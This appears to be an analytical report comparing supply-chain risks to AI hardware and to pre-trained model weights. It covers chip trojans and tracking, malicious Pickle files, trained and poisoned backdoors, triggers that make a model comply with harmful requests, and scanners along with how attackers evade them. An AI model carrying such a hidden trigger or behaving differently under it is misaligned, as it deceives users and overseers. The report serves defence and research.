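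The method is realistic. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a small device on the wire between a Supermicro board's management controller and its flash memory could change the firmware as it loaded. But nobody has published a photograph of one of the alleged boards or given one to an independent laboratory. If the chips had really reached almost 30 companies, many people could have kept one. The absence of a specimen after eight years is fairly strong evidence against an operation of that size, though much weaker evidence against a few altered boards. The story still circulates. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026), an article about NVIDIA on the Israeli news site ynet, repeated it as an allegation.

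Other allegations have even less evidence behind them. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum quoted an unnamed American defence contractor who said that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. Bloggers had speculated that something similar explained why Syrian radar failed during an Israeli air raid in 2007. Nobody has identified the processor. In May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that US experts had found undocumented radios in Chinese-made solar equipment. Reuters did not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found.

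### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had just agreed to let sales to China resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips to report their location, and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence from the chip's circuits, firmware or tests.

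NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would allow remote control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also have no kill switches or spyware and should never have any. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning that others can exploit controls built in for governments.

China had reason to ask, because Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, planned to introduce a bill on chip tracking. The bill aimed to verify where exported chips are and to stop unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. But a plan for future rules doesn't show that the H20 had a secret function.

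Neither China nor NVIDIA has offered evidence that would show an outsider whether the chips contain a backdoor. NVIDIA would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, and China had an interest in steering its companies towards domestic chips. Much of the firmware is secret, and comparing a chip with its layout would not expose a function that NVIDIA had designed in. The allegation therefore remains unsupported, although a Chinese buyer who distrusts the US government has no practical way to disprove it.

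### How a location check would work

In the simplest version, a server at a known place would run the usual attestation exchange, in which the chip signs and returns a random number, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then

distance to the chip ≤ 100 km × t.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster. To make a distant chip appear close, the smuggler would have to extract its signing key and use it on another machine near the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

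The owner can also disconnect the chip from the internet. An inspector would then know that the chip hadn't responded, but not whether it was in Shanghai or in a private data centre with strict network rules. The smuggler can keep using the chip unless it is designed to stop working without a recent check, which would be close to the kill switch that worried China.

The Chip Security Act, a House bill, required chips to have location-verification technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft did not require kill switches, and it banned features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study.

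A location check that the law requires and the vendor announces would not be tampering, because buyers would know about it, as they did with the Clipper chip. It could still make tampering easier, because it would need firmware that accepts messages from outside, and a bug in that firmware would be present in every chip that used it. A check that runs only when the owner's software passes on the request adds little to ordinary attestation, but a cautious operator would find it much harder to accept one that contacts an outside server on its own.

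### What NVIDIA has said about tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster gave a different account of the company's view in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm the account.

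Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in the answer he reports, but it is believable. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The trade associations object that nobody has tested such checks on a global scale. Both can be right, since a method that works on a few machines may fail on hundreds of thousands of chips behind firewalls in dozens of countries.

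In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which is optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, and that NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 3 December 2026, however, NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

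None of this is an admission of a hidden tracker. Foster described what NVIDIA could build, and Fleet Intelligence works only where a customer installs it. Testimony from the day before Huang's also counts against a universal tracker. When congressional investigators asked NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, whether the company knows where every export-controlled GPU is, he replied "Every one? No" (Bardella, 2026, *THE AGENDA*). Teter was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). His answer would have been false if NVIDIA received every chip's position. It could still be true if the chips had a tracking function that NVIDIA has never used, or one that an intelligence agency controls without telling the company's lawyers.

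### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill advanced slowly at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that senators moved in July to add it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control bills, and that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains.

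The committee's version was looser than the phrase "location check" suggests. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the bill became law to require it. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for the visit. The replicas and moved stickers in the alleged Super Micro scheme make this objection reasonable. A rule that audits could satisfy would require no change to the chip, so it would avoid the security risk but lose most of the benefit.

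On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders needed only his approval to attach them. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the momentum to criticism from both parties over NVIDIA's compliance with export law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The text includes language from the Chip Security Act, as *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the next day. The bill was not yet law at that point, but some version will probably take effect, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

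### Why nobody may have found a trojan in an AI accelerator

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious circuit in a data-centre AI accelerator, and MITRE's catalogue still lists tampering with AI hardware only as feasible.

How much comfort a buyer can take from this depends on how often such operations become public. If each has a probability d of coming to light, independently of the others, the chance that k operations all stay secret is

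(1 − d)ᵏ.

Nobody knows d, the probability that any one tampering operation becomes public. If it were 5%, the chance that 50 operations would all stay secret would be about 8%, and the chance for three operations would be about 86%. An empty public record is therefore decent evidence against widespread tampering but almost no evidence against a few carefully chosen attacks.

The known cases suggest that d is low, at least in the first few years. Routine inspection by an ordinary buyer exposed none of them.

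| Case | Production step | How it came to light | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | Design, by the vendor's secret owners | Internal histories reached journalists | About 50 years |
| NSA implants | Shipping | An insider leaked documents | About 4 years after the document's date |
| Fudan smart-card chip | Design | An outside researcher tried unlisted commands | About 4 years after the chip's release |
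| Pagers | Design and assembly, by a fake supplier | The attackers set them off | Months after delivery |
| Trackers in AI servers | Shipping | Resellers found some, and sources told reporters | About a year, for the 2024 shipment |

These cases are a biased sample because the table cannot include operations that are still secret. It therefore overrepresents conspicuous attacks, such as exploding pagers, and omits any tampering that has gone undetected in a chip for decades.

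There is little evidence of tampering with silicon, partly because inspection is so slow that few people have looked. Companies that take chips apart commercially mostly want to know how a competitor built them. A firm that found a trojan might also keep quiet to protect its share price, or because its government wanted to watch the attacker. Firmware is much easier to copy and examine, and investigators do find attacks there.

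Attackers may also have had little need for trojans. None of the confirmed operations required a foundry to alter a layout. The agencies bought the vendor, opened shipments or set up their own supplier, which gave them more control over who received the product. A state that wants access to one AI company's servers has the same options today, along with stolen logins and BMC flaws. These alternatives are probably a better reason to expect few trojans than the absence of known cases, but they would matter less to an attacker who wanted to disable very large numbers of accelerators at once.

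## How pre-trained model weights are compromised

An attacker can compromise a pre-trained model by hiding a program in the model file, training a backdoor into the weights, or planting examples in data that someone else will use to train a model. Like a hardware trojan, a model backdoor does nothing unusual until a chosen trigger appears. Someone who tampers with a pre-trained model already has the model, often because its developer has put the weights online, whereas someone who tampers with a chip usually has to guess which model it will run.

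The table uses the same measures of access and investment as the earlier accelerator table. The entries, again estimates, are for an attacker outside the company that develops the model. A dishonest employee of the company, or a government with power over it, could use any of these routes more easily.

| Route | Access needed | Resources needed | What could expose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | An account on a public repository, and a victim who opens the file | One programmer, for days at most | The code is in the file, where a scanner can find it |
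| Backdoor trained into the weights | A copy of the weights, and a way to get the altered version to users | One engineer and rented GPUs | The altered weights differ from the original, if the user has the original to compare |
| Poisoned training data | The ability to publish text that the developer will collect | A few hundred documents for a crude effect | The developer may filter out the documents or notice them later |

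### Who uses downloaded weights

Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, gained 1.4 million models in 2025, 41% more than in 2024, according to JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). JFrog, which sells software-security tools, also reports that 53% of organisations run AI models themselves in some form. Its report draws partly on a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals.

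On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower because users can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

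Two of the companies, Airbnb and DoorDash, gave the investigators figures on their use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

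Airbnb keeps its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data directly to China, but the servers' location doesn't change any behaviour already in the weights. The chairs also warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That could be true of any developer's model. A company's use of a Chinese model is not evidence that the model has a backdoor.

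### Malicious code in model files

Many older model files use Pickle, a format from the Python programming language. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. These instructions can import and run functions, including ones that execute system commands, so an attacker who writes them can take over the computer before anyone uses the model.

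Files in newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF can hold only data in a fixed layout, which makes them much safer to open. Many developers have switched, but not all. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

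Scanners can look for malicious code in Pickle files because Pickle has a limited set of instructions, only some of which are dangerous. They can read the instructions without executing them and report any that import or run a suspicious function. Hugging Face displays the results of several scanners beside each file, and has included VirusTotal's since October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

These scanners make many mistakes. Legitimate models sometimes use the same functions as malicious ones, so a scanner that flags functions by name raises false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, and another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of the 706. Scanners also miss malicious files, especially when they unpack a file differently from the software that will load it. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious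 models that Hugging Face's scanners did not mark as unsafe. One of the scanners apparently did not recognise the file as a Pickle file.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows a file's instructions step by step and then assesses the purpose of each suspicious function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious files included a type of attack the team had discovered itself, so attackers who study the new scanner may well find another gap. Still, developers can fix such gaps one at a time, and users can avoid most of the problem by refusing Pickle files.

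#### How many malicious uploads there are

Published counts differ by a factor of about 100, mainly because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the largest. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The issues are scanner alerts, and one model can have several.

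JFrog counts 495 malicious models on Hugging Face with "live payloads", such as code that steals passwords or gives an outsider remote control of the computer. This count measures danger much better than a count of alerts does. If all 495 had been among the 1.4 million models added in 2025, they would be about one in 2,800 of those models.

Some uploads that look malicious come from researchers testing the site's defences. JFrog describes a harmless test model that scanners marked as unsafe. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 20% of an earlier batch of flagged models opened a remote connection to the user's device. Many of them appeared to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers had made them.

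Popular models seem to be much safer than these totals suggest. Hugging Face had labelled 21 Pickle files "unsafe" in the repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, and the team classed all 21 as harmless when it used them to test scanners. Some of the 5,840 files labelled "safe" could still contain code that the site's scanners missed. These counts mostly come from searches for code, so they don't give a useful estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

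### Backdoors trained into the weights

The best-known early demonstration is BadNets, which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published in 2017. They trained a network to recognize American traffic signs, using ordinary photographs and others to which they had added a small mark, such as a yellow sticky note, and a false label. The network recognized unmarked signs almost as well as one trained only on the ordinary photographs, but it classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. After they retrained it to recognize Swedish signs, the mark still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

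Attackers use much the same method on language models. They train a finished model a little further on a mixture of normal conversations and conversations in which a trigger leads to the behaviour they want. This is cheap compared with training a model from scratch. The House committee chairs estimate that someone could remove the safeguards from one of the most capable Chinese open-weight models with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Adding a backdoor is a different task but uses similar tools.

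A backdoor's trigger can be a fixed phrase, a topic or a combination of circumstances. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) put several test backdoors in a model with seven billion weights. One made the model recommend redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

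#### Why scanners can't simply look for them

The hidden behaviour results from many weights acting together, so no single weight is suspicious by itself, as a Pickle instruction that runs a system command would be. Much of the model's normal behaviour also depends on the same weights.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1 to 24 billion weights and a backdoor that made them switch to another language. The researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that did most to process the trigger, and the ten that did most to encode the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists. A scanner that looked for a separate backdoor part would therefore not find one.

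Finding a backdoor by testing the model's answers is also difficult because, as with a chip, there are too many possible triggers to try. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. But a model's trigger is usually less exact than a circuit's. Part of the phrase, or even one token, is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search much shorter. The tester would still have to recognise the bad answer, which could be hard if the backdoor only makes the model write slightly less secure software.

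### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also add a backdoor without access to the model, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In the past, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens.

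The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and several hundred random tokens. They intended to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They trained 72 models, repeating each combination three times and varying the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes.

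The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

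Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned some of the examples used to teach an already trained model to refuse harmful requests, and a trigger then made it comply with them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when there was a hundred times more clean data.

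#### What the 250-document result leaves open

Making a model produce gibberish would rarely help an attacker much. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into software only under certain conditions might take many more documents, but the study did not test this. It also did not test models larger than 13 billion weights, although many models in use are larger.

The study also stopped before the extensive training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, so the researchers don't know how often such a backdoor would survive that training. When they continued training the model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

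The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. This is feasible: Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But developers filter what they collect, and pages that turn into random words halfway through are fairly easy to catch. A poisoner also can't choose which developer collects the pages or check whether the attack worked until the model is public. In this respect poisoning resembles an attack at a foundry, though a poisoning attempt costs almost nothing.

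### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in any realistic amount of time. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

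One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, the same technique vendors use to approve firmware. The altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a user could test the model for years without finding an input that activates the backdoor. This method works with any model, but the proof that it is undetectable covers only users who see the model's answers and not its weights. A user who has downloaded the weights could look for the part that checks signatures.

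A second version of the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly but tampers with the random numbers from which training starts. To find the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume is extremely hard. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has extended it to the way developers train large language models, though a similar backdoor may be possible there.

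More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can use poisoned data to teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, whenever a backdoor worked for the attacker, the defender could also learn the trigger.

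But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a company that suspects nothing doesn't have them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the second version by Goldwasser and colleagues. Someone who distributes an altered copy of a popular model can do both.

### Detection methods from 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, including the examples that created the backdoor. It works in three steps:

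1. It gives the model the special markers that normally open a conversation, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. It searches those fragments for phrases that stand out.
3. It tries each phrase as a possible trigger and ranks the candidates. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

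The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, and it would be too unreliable for a site that gains more than a million models a year. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

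Haselhorst and colleagues instead start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations differ most.

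They tested this with 518 groups of prompts and scored how high the relevant groups ranked, with 1 as a perfect score. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed code word, it was only 0.40, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble a code word. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, so an investigator with a less suitable set of prompts might do worse. The method produces a list of suspicious topics, and a person still has to work out whether any of them points to a backdoor. However, it found backdoors that Microsoft's method might miss. When the researchers tried Microsoft's method on one of their own backdoors, it found only weak signs of memorised data.

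*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it failed on all 16 models whose attacker knew about it and kept the changes away from the weights it examined. In the eight cases with the simplest disguise, avoiding detection did not make the backdoor less reliable, and it still worked every time.

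Attackers who can download a weight scanner have the same advantage as they do against trojan detectors for chip designs. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their method and found that hiding the backdoor from it also weakened the backdoor. This is promising, but they tried only one general kind of evasion. Scanning the weights also reveals little about a backdoor like *HAMLOCK*'s, which needs a malicious chip to complete it.

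### Removing a backdoor

If a model file contains malicious code, its owner can delete the file and get the weights in a safer format. The computer that opened the file is a bigger problem, because the attacker may already have stolen passwords or installed other software.

A backdoor in the weights is harder to remove. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes how harmless training that rewards a model for good answers can even strengthen a backdoor planted earlier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised method that improved removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger, though this has been shown only in the models its developers tested.

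Finding the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger is not enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched language when given a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off certain features later in the model's processing did stop it.

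The surest repair is to replace the model, which costs far less than replacing accelerators. This takes minutes if the owner only has to download another model, but longer if a company has built other software around the old one's behavior. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months. The original developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, adapted and renamed.

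### What a signature proves about a model

A developer can sign a model much as a vendor signs firmware. The developer signs a list of hashes of the model's files, and anyone who downloads the model can check the files against that list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Signing takes little effort, and it lets users detect whether an attacker has swapped the files on a repository or altered them during download.

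A signed model can contain a backdoor, just as signed firmware can contain a bug. The developer may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or may have added the backdoor deliberately before signing. The signature also stops applying once somebody adapts the model or compresses it to run on a smaller machine, because the hashes change. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but the user then has to decide whether to trust that person too.

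Provenance records are meant to cover this history. They can list the model a new version came from, the data its makers added and the companies that handled it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committee chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials" and a model provenance standard. A bill of materials would help a company find every product that contains a model with a known problem. But suppliers write their own entries, so a supplier that wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out.

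Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger check, in which the developer proves mathematically that it followed the agreed training procedure and used random numbers it could not choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't reveal poisoned documents, because a developer can follow the procedure perfectly and still train on them.

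## Why hardware is judged the lower risk, and when that judgment fails

### Who holds the view

No major government or industry guide to AI supply chains appears to state outright that hardware is a lower risk than pre-trained weights. The guides mostly cover data and models at greater length than chips. This shows where security specialists focus, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit ranking would be.

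*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names software tools, pre-trained models and training datasets as the three main resources that attackers could poison. Lohn considers poison in a model even harder to detect than poison in a dataset, because whoever shares the model may withhold the training data or supply a clean set that they never used. The brief covers resources that developers share publicly, which excludes chips, so their absence from the list doesn't mean that Lohn judged them a lower risk.

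The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is similarly limited because the industry group's software supply-chain team wrote it. It treats hardware mainly as equipment that can fail and interrupt a service, and calls software flaws "particularly concerning". Google Cloud names data poisoning, flaws in training software and tampering with models as the significant threats. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, mentions hardware only in passing. It calls data the "800 lb. Gorilla" of the machine-learning supply chain and warns about models from open repositories.

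The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published its guidance with agencies, including the NSA, from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance describes four kinds of attack on models but gives hardware only a few short paragraphs, on the grounds that most hardware risks "mirror" those of conventional computers. It adds that accelerators have their own drivers and firmware. Hardware risks can still be large even if they are familiar, and the agencies do not compare their size with that of the risk from a poisoned model.

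RAND, an American research institute, comes closer to a ranking in its report on theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels and puts strong limits on hardware providers only at the fifth, for laboratories facing the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But it puts equivalent limits on software providers at the same level, and from the third level it already wants laboratories to buy hardware with security in mind.

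Some specialists emphasise the danger of hardware. Herpig (2020) warns in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* that flaws in AI chips could have a "staggering impact" because so few companies make them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for meeting RAND's fifth security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists firmware implants alongside poisoned data without ranking them.

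The view that hardware is safer is therefore common, but it is not an established consensus. MITRE's labels, "Feasible" for hardware and "Realized" for models, are the closest thing to an official comparison. They only cover what attackers have already done, so the judgment depends on the arguments for it.

### Cost, suppliers and knowledge of the model

For most buyers, cost is a good reason to judge hardware the lower risk. One engineer with rented GPUs can put a backdoor in a model, while altering a chip usually takes an insider or a large team, which excludes nearly all criminals but not states. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND warns against judging a state by the full price of an attack, because a state builds tools and access once and then reuses them. An intelligence agency that already has a source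 in a packaging plant pays only for the next change. Cost therefore protects only buyers that a capable state wouldn't bother to attack, which almost certainly includes a furniture retailer.

Chip suppliers also have more to lose than people who upload models. TSMC risks its contracts with NVIDIA and AMD, while an anonymous uploader risks an account. Fear of losing customers restrains a company's managers, but it does much less to restrain a bribed employee or a government that can give the managers orders.

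Having few suppliers also makes any successful attack reach further, which worries Herpig. Popular models can spread an attack widely too, and Herpig expects most attacks on them to hit whoever happens to download the model. Victims of a compromised model can usually find another in an afternoon, but a company with 10,000 compromised accelerators may wait a year for replacements. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where the market allows it. For accelerators, this gives less independence than it seems to, because rival designers share foundries, memory makers and design software.

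A more technical reason is that an attacker who inserts a trojan during manufacture won't know which model the chip will run. Warnecke and colleagues accept this and get around it by loading the malicious values later. Models have also become easier to guess. Nearly all large language models are transformers that use a handful of number formats and spend most of their time on the same kinds of matrix multiplication, and thousands of companies run the same few open-weight families. A chip designer in 2026 could reasonably guess the structure of the models that the chip will run in 2028, though not weights that don't exist yet.

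Someone at a foundry therefore still knows too little to manipulate a buyer's machines precisely, but an attacker who only wants to switch them off doesn't need that knowledge.

### What the checks and the known cases are worth

Chip companies spend most of their design time on verification, and model developers have nothing as rigorous. This is a weaker argument for hardware than it sounds, because those checks mainly look for accidental flaws, and the published inspection methods have been shown to work only on chips several generations older than Blackwell. Rekhi, Goren and Guo, in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, summarise a January 2026 meeting of experts from industry, universities and government. The meeting's recommendations, which NIST (2026) released, include verifiable components and ways to verify hardware at scale, so the experts evidently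 don't regard either problem as solved.

Weights are in some ways easier to examine than chips. Anyone can copy a model, test the copy as often as they like and try several scanners on it, while the most thorough inspection of a chip destroys it. But a chip's arithmetic is easier to check for errors, because an engineer can state exactly what a multiplier should output, while nobody can do that for most of the questions people ask a language model.

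Known attacks also suggest that hardware is the lower risk. Attackers have uploaded hundreds of malicious models, while nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan in a data-centre accelerator. But the comparison is unfair, because most of those uploads contained ordinary malicious code, which a safer file format would have prevented. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says that most incidents still hit developers' tools and open-source packages, while manipulated weights remain mainly in research. If this one vendor's experience is representative, there are few known attacks using either backdoored weights or silicon trojans, and the number of malicious uploads is little evidence of which is more common.

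A lack of publicly reported attacks is also weaker evidence of safety when the likely attackers are good at staying hidden. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can tamper with weights too, but they are nearly the only plausible attackers on chips, so this underreporting matters more for chips.

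The best reason for an ordinary company to worry little about hardware trojans is probably that attackers have easier routes. Someone who can steal an administrator's password has no need to corrupt a foundry. But this reason gets weaker as the buyer's other defences get stronger. If a laboratory disconnects its network, vets its staff and reviews all its code, those routes become difficult, and an attacker who still wants its weights may turn to the hardware.

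### Running the model again on another maker's chip

Arithmetic has a right answer, so a buyer can check a chip by running the same model on another maker's chip and comparing the results. But a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because chips that haven't been tampered with also give different results.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) lists several things that change the order of addition, including the design of the GPU, the software version and how many requests the server processes together, so two runs can differ slightly even on the same GPU.

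Small rounding differences can change what a language model writes. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and if the top two are almost tied, rounding can decide which one it picks. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the two texts become increasingly different. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an analysis in which the probabilities of the top two tokens were a fraction of a percent apart at the points where outputs diverged. Special software can remove the variation on one type of GPU, but it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and doesn't make outputs match across different types.

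Comparing finished texts is therefore nearly useless. A better test is to give the second chip the text the first one wrote and compare their scores at each step. *TAO* (2025) describes a more detailed version that sets a tolerance for each operation in the network and accepts any result within it. Such a test would catch a trojan that pushes a stop sign's score far above its proper value, if the test inputs included the trigger.

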